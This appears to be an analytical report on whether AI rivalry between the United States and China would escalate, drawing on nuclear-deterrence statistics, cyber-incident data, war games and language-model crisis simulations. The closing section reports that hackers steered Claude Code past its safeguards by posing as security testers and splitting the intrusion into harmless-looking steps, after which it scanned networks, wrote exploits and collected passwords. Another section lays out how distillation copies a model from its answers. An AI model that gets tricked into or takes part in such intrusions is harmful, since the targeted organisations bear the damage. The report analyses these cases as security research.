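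*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) reported that the odds of war are much lower between two nuclear states, but that such states take more risks in minor disputes, a pattern known as the stability-instability paradox. Disputes and wars were both more likely when only one side had nuclear weapons. The study covered all pairs of states in the international system, controlled for other influences on war, and used a regression method that allows for the similarity between one year and the next in the same pair.

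The main estimate was so large that it should have raised doubts. *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence* (Steward, 2017) reports that pairs without nuclear weapons were estimated to be between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times more likely to go to war than nuclear pairs, with 95 percent confidence. Steward, an American officer with a doctorate in mathematics, attributes this to a statistical problem called separation. If the data contain no war between nuclear states, the best-fitting probability of one is zero, and any other probability is infinitely larger. Software that searches for the best fit can then produce an enormous but meaningless number.

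Bell and Miller (2013) describe how they obtained the original data and code, reproduced the result and found a computational error that had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. Their full article appeared in 2015. They used a method that still gives a finite answer when an event never occurs, and Steward reports these estimates of how likely war was in pairs without nuclear weapons, compared with nuclear pairs:

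| Treatment of the 1999 Kargil conflict | Estimated ratio | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted as a war | 1.606 | 0.088 to 30.079 |
| Counted as a war | 0.471 | 0.077 to 2.985 |

A ratio above 1 means that nuclear pairs were more peaceful. (The caption of Steward's table says the opposite, which can't be right, because adding a war between two nuclear states must make nuclear pairs look more warlike.) Reclassifying one conflict, Kargil, changes the estimate from nuclear pairs being safer to their being more dangerous. Both intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. With Kargil left out, nuclear pairs could be anywhere from 30 times less likely to 11 times more likely to fight. Bell and Miller showed that this kind of evidence can't establish whether nuclear weapons prevent war.

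Bell and Miller also found little sign of the paradox in minor disputes after accounting for how often a pair of countries had fought before both had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, for example, had already fought three wars by 1971, so comparing them with an average pair would wrongly attribute a much older conflict to nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict between nuclear states and opponents without nuclear weapons, mostly new opponents, perhaps because the nuclear states' interests had widened. But that finding is in doubt, because Suh reexamined the quantitative evidence in *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* and found that nuclear states were no more likely than others to start disputes, and less likely to be involved in them.

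In *No paradox here*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) argue that both Rauchhaus and Bell and Miller made the wrong comparison. Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954 to 2010 contain 1,115 pair-years from 44 nuclear pairs and 513,622 pair-years without nuclear weapons. A non-nuclear pair such as Tanzania and Turkey is no guide to how India and Pakistan would have behaved without the bomb. Many nuclear pairs, such as Britain and France, are also irrelevant, and 25 of the 44 had no conflict at all.

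Their figures show that a few rivalries account for most of the conflict between nuclear states. Each pair of states has a conflict score for each year, or pair-year, starting at 0 for no dispute. India and Pakistan average 3.54, compared with 1.09 for the United States and China and 1.00 for the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. When each pair's average is multiplied by its number of years, India and Pakistan account for about a quarter of all the conflict, in 2 percent of the pair-years. The five most conflict-prone pairs account for about 85 percent, but they supply only 193 pair-years. If each of those pairs had a 1 percent chance of war every year, and the years were independent, there would still be about a 42 percent chance of seeing no more than one war. At that rate, a pair would be more likely than not to fight within seventy years, so the long peace between nuclear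 powers is compatible with an unacceptable risk of war.

Bailo and Goldsmith used a different method, synthetic control. They compared each real pair of rivals with an artificial pair, built from a weighted mixture of other pairs with a similar record of conflict before both rivals had nuclear weapons. If the real pair later fought much more than the artificial one, nuclear weapons might be the reason. This happened with India and Pakistan, but not with China and India or the United States and North Korea, so the paradox held in one case out of three. The method is better suited to the question, but three cases are very few, and the data for North Korea cover only four years after its first nuclear test. The study's data also end before 2020, when at least twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops.

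Two other studies suggest that evidence for the paradox may depend on how its terms are defined. The theory concerns the stability of the nuclear balance, and two states can both have nuclear weapons without having a stable balance. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, therefore compares nuclear pairs with one another. In Trager's formal model, an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. In the data, stable balances are associated with far more disputes. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier results were mixed because datasets left out indirect conflict. When they included it, they found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. For the United States and China, that makes contests in third countries a more likely form of lesser conflict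 than a direct clash.

### Kargil as a test

In the spring of 1999 Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the Line of Control in Kashmir. India fought to retake them with infantry, artillery and aircraft but kept its forces on its own side of the line. Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure. The fighting killed about a thousand people, the usual threshold for a war in these datasets. According to Steward, a margin of only about 100 deaths decides whether the conflict counts as a war.

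Kargil fits the paradox so well that scholars have used it to support opposite claims. Gerchicoff, in *Restraining Kargil*, credits nuclear deterrence with keeping the fighting limited. Others think nuclear weapons made Pakistan bold enough to start it. Both could be true, but each depends on what leaders were thinking. Bailo and Goldsmith show how little the record helps to settle the question by comparing two experts' explanations of why India did not cross the Line of Control. Kapur cites the Indian army chief, who said the government wanted international support. Šumit Ganguly dismisses that explanation because the public was angry and an election was near. He infers that Pakistan's bomb must have restrained India, but admits he has no incontrovertible public statement to prove it.

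The evidence that nuclear weapons emboldened Pakistan is no firmer. Kapur used Benazir Bhutto's remark that nuclear weapons deterred India from conventional war, but this shows that she believed in deterrence, not that it led the army to attack. She was also not in office during the Kargil war. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* rejects the argument altogether, disagreeing with two analysts who think the effect was real but temporary.

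Later crises between India and Pakistan are better evidence of how such a rivalry changes. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) finds that India widened and intensified its responses to terrorism across three crises between 2016 and 2025, and that Pakistan responded with increasing intensity in 2019 and 2025. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, still thinks all-out war is unlikely but sees a continuing risk of escalation, partly because the two governments don't use their crisis communication channels. If the United States and China began to sabotage each other's AI projects regularly, each exchange that ended without war might likewise encourage a harsher one.

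Surviving a crisis is weak evidence that it was safe. Steward counts three crises in which nuclear war seemed a real possibility: Cuba in 1962, the Middle East in 1973 and Kargil. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, there would still have been a 73 percent chance of getting through all three without one.

### Cyber incidents between rivals

Hacking offers many more cases than nuclear crises do. Valeriano and Maness's *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014) found that only 20 of 126 active rivalries had seen any cyber conflict. An earlier working paper by Valeriano counted 106 incidents in 44 disputes, with low intensity and short duration, according to Washington Monthly's *What's the Real Cybersecurity Risk* (2013). Another version of the data had 110 incidents, only three of which had any connection to wider international tensions,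 according to *Cyber Spillover*, a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva.

Most incidents also had no statistically significant effect on how the rivals treated each other. According to another post on Duck of Minerva, the exception was the denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working. These attacks are brief and do little damage, yet they made relations worse, possibly because everyone notices them and a government can't easily pretend nothing happened. The theft of an AI model might leave no such public sign.

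The dataset has since grown to 429 incidents, and Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023) still conclude that people tend to exaggerate the use and impact of cyber operations. Valeriano and Jensen argue for restraint in American policy in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*.

All these counts depend on public reports, and Washington Monthly warned early on that they are probably biased. The bias could run in either direction. Undiscovered operations caused no public crisis, so the true share that escalated may be even lower than 3 percent. But a government can answer a secret intrusion with another secret intrusion, so a count of public retaliation will understate how often states retaliate. Even Stuxnet became public only because a small Belarusian security company came across it.

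A contributor to a scholarly roundtable at H-Diplo/ISSF (2016) objected to studying cyber conflict through pairs of rival states at all. Companies, criminals and other groups often matter more than governments in cyber conflict, and a large market has grown up around reports of incidents and the tools for causing them. The objection applies especially to frontier AI, where the likely victim of an intrusion is a company.

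### From bombs and centrifuges to AI companies

In the nuclear cases, states seldom had a reason to attack a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, because a preventive strike lost most of its purpose once the target had a bomb. China in 1969 is the closest to an exception. In an AI race, the United States and China already have nuclear arsenals, and each could still have a strong reason to stop the other's project. No state has openly attacked the weapons programme of a well-armed nuclear power, but this is only mildly reassuring because few states have ever had much to gain from doing so.

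Iraq and Iran worked towards a nuclear bomb for many years, so losing a few months hardly mattered. Six months might decide an AI race if progress were as fast as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, so an attacker might accept an operation no more effective than Stuxnet. But the Osirak raid showed that people and their knowledge survive the loss of a building. A developer that lost a data centre could continue on whatever computers it could find, probably in greater secrecy.

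None of the earlier programmes belonged to private firms. The Manhattan Project relied on companies such as DuPont, but the government owned the plants and controlled the work. The closest precedent for theft from a business came in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor in the European uranium industry and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. No government treated that theft as an act of war, although it helped to produce a new nuclear power. A frontier AI company may prefer to keep an intrusion quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors. Its government might then learn of the theft too late to respond, or might first learn of it from a newspaper and feel that it had to respond publicly.

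## War games, survey experiments and simulated crises

Nobody has recorded a great power attacking another's AI project, so researchers who want to know how a government would respond have to use hypothetical crises. They describe them to members of the public, act them out with officials and students, or let language models play the leaders.

Games can also help show whether a threat changed a rival's plans. When a state threatens a rival in a real crisis and the rival does nothing, an observer can't tell whether the threat worked or the rival never planned to act. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, point out that in a game, researchers can record a player's plan before the threat arrives. But players suffer no real losses, and the designer decides which dangers they face.

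### What the public would support

In a survey experiment, respondents read about an imaginary event whose details vary at random, so researchers can attribute differences in the answers to those details. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider used this method to test whether people would respond to a cyberattack as they would to an equally damaging physical attack. Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, reports that many of their roughly 1,000 respondents would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyberattack that did as much harm as an airstrike. Some feared that the United States would suffer more in a long exchange because it depends more on the internet.

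Few real cyberattacks have done nearly as much damage as a bombing raid, so the incident statistics can't separate the effect of the means of attack from the effect of the damage. Gartzke attributed the restraint to the limited harm that hacking usually does to the victim, but Kreps and Schneider's result suggests that people would hold back even if the harm were severe.

Secrecy may partly explain why cyberattacks draw a muted reaction. *Responding to Uncertainty* reports that covertness reduces support for retaliation against physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. If that is right, a saboteur who secretly damaged a data centre's cooling system might meet the same reaction as a hacker.

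Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that American casualties from a cyberattack sharply raised support for airstrikes. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, varied several features of an attack at once and found public support for retaliation in kind. According to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, Leal and Musgrave's respondents favoured harsher responses as an attack seemed more severe, with no clear point at which opinion shifted. Whether the victim was a business, a hospital or the military affected their answers much less.

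Copying a model's weights kills nobody, so voters might consider it mild. They would also depend on officials and newspapers to tell them what the loss meant. A government that believed it had lost its strategic position could try to persuade them that the loss was serious, but none of these surveys tested how well that would work.

Most of this evidence comes from Americans. Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* describes polls in Russia, the United States and Israel in which Americans preferred proportional responses, while Russians tended either to escalate or to de-escalate. It also warns that a technologically weaker state may escalate after an attack by a stronger one, because feeling inadequate makes it want to regain control. If that applies to AI, an American operation against a Chinese laboratory could be more dangerous than a Chinese operation against an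 American one. But polls of the public are poor evidence for this, since a few Chinese leaders would decide how to respond.

### Hacking in a crisis

War games make people argue in groups, which is closer to how governments decide. In the games described in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), players representing Beijing preferred to wait, gather more intelligence and lobby other governments. Respondents in a related survey of 800 online workers had a similar preference, with 52 percent choosing to de-escalate, 30 percent minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent stronger action. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019), Jensen and Valeriano concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations give leaders a way out of a crisis.

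These results agree with the incident counts, which also show little escalation after cyberattacks. The three methods have different faults, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that at least ordinary intrusions lead to little escalation. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) accepts that record but warns about a crisis between the United States and China. A government that found intruders in its military networks might strike before they could do damage, or mistake spies for saboteurs.

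Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied the most alarming version of that crisis, in which the hackers can reach the systems that control nuclear weapons. They ran their game with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a country in a border dispute with a rival of equal military strength.

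In the first of two scenarios, the rival provoked an uprising in the region and claimed it. In the second, the rival invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 actions. They had no live opponent, so Schneider and colleagues could compare how different teams responded to the same situation.

Two things varied at random. Some teams had an exploit, a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system and temporarily prevent a launch. Some had a vulnerability, which meant that the rival could do the same to them. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The other results, as percentages of teams, were:

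| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Attacked the rival's nuclear command system, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41 | 82 | 21 |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38 | 92 | 11 |
| Vulnerability only | 28 | Just over 30, both groups together | 0 |
| Neither | 28 | Just over 30, both groups together | 0 |

The vulnerable teams mostly became more careful, although many theorists had expected a state that fears losing control of its weapons to be tempted to use them early. Some players doubted that their own weapons would work. The teams that could disable the enemy's weapons took greater risks. Of the 43 that planned to attack the rival's nuclear forces in the second scenario, 19 combined hacking with other means, such as air strikes or special forces, and only four planned to attack without hacking.

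The players also seemed to trust the exploit too much. The instructions described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost identical terms, including the doubt about how long the effect would last, yet teams relied on the exploit and often played down the vulnerability. In the second scenario, almost a third of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

Only about ten teams, or 9 percent, used nuclear weapons in the second scenario. If half of all teams had an exploit and it made no difference, the probability that all ten would come from that half is about 1 in 1,000, so the exploit's effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 21 and 11 percent is much less certain because it depends on about three teams.

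Several of the vulnerable teams gave junior commanders authority to launch, or planned to automate retaliation, so that hackers could not stop them from retaliating. One team took such a step in the first scenario and also listed a successful attack on its command system as a reason to retaliate with nuclear weapons. This policy may deter an intruder who learns of it in time, but it also means that an intrusion nobody intended as an attack could start a nuclear war.

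More than half the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 27 percent had worked in government and 16 percent called themselves nuclear experts. Both experts and students used the exploit, so expertise did not reliably prevent the overconfidence. The larger problem is that Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more effective than any real one is likely to be. Earlier work had found that cyber operations rarely affected behaviour, and they wanted a fair chance of seeing an effect. The percentages are therefore not a forecast, but the game does show what people might do if they believed they had such a weapon.

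Among teams with only an exploit, the share that attacked the rival's nuclear command system rose from 45 percent in the first scenario to 82 percent in the second. This result differs from the incident statistics, which come mostly from calm periods, and gives some support to Healey and Jervis's view that cyber capabilities can speed up escalation in an acute crisis.

The game provides less evidence about unequal rivals, because the two countries were otherwise identical. When Schneider and colleagues asked players how a stronger or weaker opponent would have changed their plans, at least 40 percent said in each case that they would have hacked more. But people often predict their own behaviour badly, and these players never faced such an opponent.

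### Whether threats stop hackers

Booth and Reddie wanted to observe successful threats in their game Tantalus. According to Sandia Lab News (2024), three players lead imaginary countries through 12 to 18 rounds, building up mining, infrastructure and manufacturing while fending off attacks. They can spy on each other or use physical, cyber or nuclear force. In each round, they plan an action, exchange threats, and may then revise the plan before carrying it out. The researchers count it as deterrence when a player cancels an attack after hearing a threat.

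Across 394 games with 1,090 players, a threat was about as likely to stop a planned cyberattack as a planned physical one, which contradicts the common view that deterrence hardly works in cyberspace. But players issued far fewer threats when they faced possible cyber operations, and they seemed to accept hacking as inevitable. Threats to use cyber weapons worked less well than nuclear threats.

The equal success rates may make cyber deterrence look more effective than it is. If players issued threats against hacking only when they thought the threats would work, those cases were easier than average, and issuing more threats would have lowered the success rate. An experiment that assigned threats at random would avoid this problem.

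Tantalus is also only indirectly relevant to MAIM, because the game involved threats of punishment rather than denial. It does suggest that a government could deter the theft of model weights more often than it tries to. But the game can't show whether a real government would believe that its rival could identify the thief and was willing to retaliate over a computer file.

### Games about advanced AI

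RAND has run "Day After AGI" exercises on AI rivalry. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left to act, which depended on what they took AGI to mean. Those who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

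This supports Mueller's claim that beliefs about AGI matter more than its actual capabilities. The participants disagreed about the same scenario, so the scenario alone can't explain the difference. But people who already favour a hard line may also be more inclined to believe in a decisive lead, in which case changing that belief might not change the policy.

Such exercises mainly explore problems and seldom test one explanation against another. The few tabletop games that Abecassis described, for instance, can't show how common mutual sabotage would be. The results also depend on the rules. Players will sabotage each other often if the designer makes sabotage easy and hard to trace, and telling every player that AGI brings permanent victory largely determines how the game ends.

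A better experiment would vary that last belief. Every team would learn that a rival had copied its best model, but only half would hear from their intelligence services that the loss could be decisive. If the designers expected this warning to raise the share of teams choosing an attack from 10 to 30 percent, they would need about 124 teams, 62 in each half, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is slightly more than Schneider and colleagues recruited at a dozen sessions over several years.

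RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI is studying how AI competition could cause crises and how to avoid them. Without larger experiments, though, games about AI rivalry will remain more useful for suggesting what could go wrong than for estimating how likely it is.

### Crises played by language models

Language models are much easier to use as war game participants than officials are. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated American-Chinese crisis. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models in that comparison were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and that the wording of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

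Payne, of King's College London, thought most such studies were too short to show how reputations form. He had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. Some scenarios had a deadline, and others could run for up to 40 turns.

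On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more severe one, and only that side knew about the change.

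| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons, including self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. After one side resorted to nuclear signalling or anything more severe, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing badly.

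GPT-5.2 showed the most striking change, using tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Its opponents had often come to predict restraint. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and interpreted an earlier, unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

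If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's wins would be split at least this unevenly between games with and without deadlines about 3 percent of the time by chance. But Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was run both with and without a deadline. Running the same scenario both ways would reveal more about the deadline's effect than adding new scenarios.

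### Models and people

At first sight, the models were far more willing than people to use nuclear weapons: between 64 and 86 percent of appearances, compared with 9 percent of the teams in Schneider's harsher scenario. The comparison is misleading, though, because her teams made one decision about that scenario, while Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a human team had a 9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 16 turns, and the turns were independent, the chance that it would do so at least once would be

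1 − 0.91^16 ≈ 0.78.

That roughly matches what the models did. Real turns are not independent, and the human teams used no nuclear weapons in the milder scenario, so this does not show that people are as dangerous as the models. But the length of the game could explain much of the gap.

A longer game can't explain the lack of concessions, since it offers more chances to make one. Few of Schneider's teams wanted to give up territory either, but the teams relied heavily on diplomacy in the first scenario and often said they aimed to restore the previous situation. Payne suggests that training may have made capitulation harder for the models to learn than escalation, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game's design may also have discouraged concessions, because every contest ended with a winner and yielding ground moved a side closer to losing.

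Some of the behaviour also came from the instructions. The prompts gave one of the two leaders an unpredictable, risk-tolerant character, so Gemini may partly have been playing that role when it described its own unpredictability as a tool. In the scenarios about a rising and a declining power, Payne counts reasoning about closing windows of opportunity as strong support for the theory that such shifts cause wars. But the prompts may have suggested that reasoning, because Claude noted in one of those games that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again".

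Payne also finds support for Thomas Schelling's ideas about commitment and Herman Kahn's about escalation. But the models were very probably trained on both men's books and decades of commentary on them, so Schelling-like reasoning in their output is weak evidence that Schelling was right about governments. Payne accepts that researchers need to calibrate simulations against known patterns of human reasoning before using them to study states.

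The findings apply more directly to the use of AI models. Payne writes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI could assist decisions in a crisis. If they tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended scenarios, they might conclude that it was too passive, and then rely on it in an emergency with a time limit. A government that believed its rival was months from superintelligence would face that kind of emergency.

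## The public record of espionage, model copying and intrusion

People have already stolen AI technology from American companies, and hackers have used AI to break into organisations around the world. The public evidence for these events varies widely in quality. In court, the defence can challenge the evidence. A company that reports an intrusion from its own logs may be right, but outsiders can rarely check. Unnamed officials have even less to lose than a company does if they are wrong.

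| Event | Best public evidence | Main point still unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of Google's AI designs, 2022–23 | A jury verdict that the judge let stand, now under appeal | Any role for the Chinese government |
| Copying of Claude by distillation, reported in February 2026 | Anthropic's own logs, with some support from other companies | How much the Chinese models gained |
| GTG-1002 hacking campaign, 2025 | Anthropic's own logs | That the Chinese state ran it |
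| Breaches of US agencies, 2026 | Unnamed officials | Who did it and what they took |
| Spies inside AI laboratories | A former employee's assertion | Whether there are any |
| American intrusion into Huawei, reported in 2014 | Leaked American documents | How useful the stolen material was |

### The engineer who copied Google's designs

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded those.

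The pages explained how Google builds the computers that train large AI models. They covered its custom chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. These secrets concerned how to produce a model, not the weights of a finished one. A thief would still have needed the chips, though good designs might have helped a company get more out of the chips it could buy.

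While still employed at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and then founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identity card at Google's offices to make him appear to be at work while he was in China.

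Economic espionage charges require a connection to a foreign state, while trade-secret theft charges do not, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier, according to Courthouse News, that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft. But prosecutors did have to show that Ding knew or intended that it would benefit one. On 20 August 2026, Chhabria decided that they had not shown this and threw out all seven espionage convictions.

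The judge based his reasoning largely on timing. Ding had already finished uploading the files when he applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023 and said he wanted to help China reach international standards in computing power. This later evidence suggested only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", the judge wrote, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge saw no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets.

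On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient. Ding must also pay Google more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing. The government can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury, and in October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him, as Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

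Ding's theft is the best-established theft of AI technology in the public record, but the court did not find that it was an act of state. Ding hoped to get rich, so an American threat to retaliate against Beijing would probably not have deterred him. China's policies may still have encouraged him, because a government that rewards people for bringing home advanced technology creates a market for stolen designs even if it doesn't order anyone to steal them.

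### Claims about spies on the staff

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, has made the broader claim that spies are working inside the AI laboratories. The claim is unproven, and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, has criticised it. Ding's case makes it easier to believe that an insider could take secrets unnoticed, but it is not an example of what Coxon alleges, because the court found no proof that Ding was working for a government.

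Acting on such a suspicion could also do harm. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and its security checks flag both spies but also 2 percent of everyone else. The laboratory would then suspect about 40 innocent people along with the two spies. If suspicion fell mainly on Chinese-born researchers, some of the innocent might go to work for a Chinese competitor and legally take their knowledge with them.

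### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can reproduce some of a model's abilities without getting near its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. It usually works roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a large number of prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty computer code, and sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher.
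2. It collects the answers and discards the bad ones. With code, it can run each program and keep only those that work.
3. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the teacher's answers when given the same prompts.
4. It may then give the student new tasks, use the teacher to grade the results, and adjust the student towards the answers that scored well.

The third step uses ordinary training. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. If the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the student's error on that answer is

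−[ln q(y₁) + ln q(y₂) + … + ln q(yₙ)],

where q is the probability that the student gave each token, taking into account the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the student gave a probability of 0.2 to a token in the teacher's answer. That token adds 1.61 to the error. If training raises the probability to 0.6, it adds only 0.51. Over millions of tokens, the student's answers come to resemble the teacher's. An answer that includes the reasoning gives the student much more to imitate than a bare result, so copiers try to get the teacher to write its reasoning out.

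Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) then accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

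Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that controlled large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. In others, it had Claude grade answers, as in the fourth step above.

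Anthropic has high confidence in these attributions. It relied on IP addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which it matched to named researchers or to the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies saw the same actors on their own systems. This is good evidence if Anthropic describes it accurately, but the company has not released the underlying logs and has a commercial interest in the result. It also supports export controls on chips and used the episode to argue for them.

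The figures are weaker evidence for Anthropic's further claim that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. A small number can still matter if the prompts are well chosen. DeepSeek has said that it trained a set of smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with its own R1 model, so 150,000 exchanges is not a trivial number. But measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies could do.

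Fortune (2026) asked where industry standard practice begins. Anthropic complains that the companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. A breach of contract is very different from an attack on a state, however valuable the answers the companies obtained.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, nevertheless issued a memorandum on 23 April 2026 accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. He said the government would share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable, according to The Next Web. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. ASIS International reports that OpenAI and Anthropic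 have both told that committee they detected distillation from China.

The memorandum is more official than a company's blog post, but it may not be much more independent. If the government relied mainly on what the companies had told it, its accusation largely repeats theirs. Kratsios also concedes, in a passage quoted by Asia Times, that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", which press coverage can easily obscure. He worries instead that they do well on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and that copiers can strip out safety measures.

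A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, responding as an academic body and not for the Chinese government, described the memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls. It saw in the memorandum a deeper American unease over China's progress, especially with open-source models. The centre may be right about American motives, but the US government could be uneasy about China's progress and still be right that Chinese companies are copying models.

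Distillation seems less dangerous to peace than the theft of weights. A distilled model generally remains a step behind the original, whose owner can close accounts, check customers' identities or hide the model's reasoning without any risk of war. Distillation is also a steady loss through many small acts, a pattern that the theory of lesser conflict handles badly. Sixteen million exchanges with Claude might help a competitor a good deal, though no single one would justify a crisis.

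### Hacking with AI

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Two months later it announced that a hacking group it called GTG-1002 had used the tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers had told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing and split the work into small steps that looked harmless. According to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), Claude scanned networks, wrote code to exploit their flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data.

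Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Taken literally, this would let the same number of hackers run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not exist, so someone had to check its output. The campaign succeeded in only a few cases. Early coverage repeated a figure of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic soon corrected to thousands in total, often several per second.

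The campaign's existence is fairly well established, since Anthropic could see the hackers' instructions on its own systems. The hackers' identity is less certain. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state was behind them, but independent agencies had not confirmed this at the time, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the claim "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had identified the group and which organisations the hackers had attacked.

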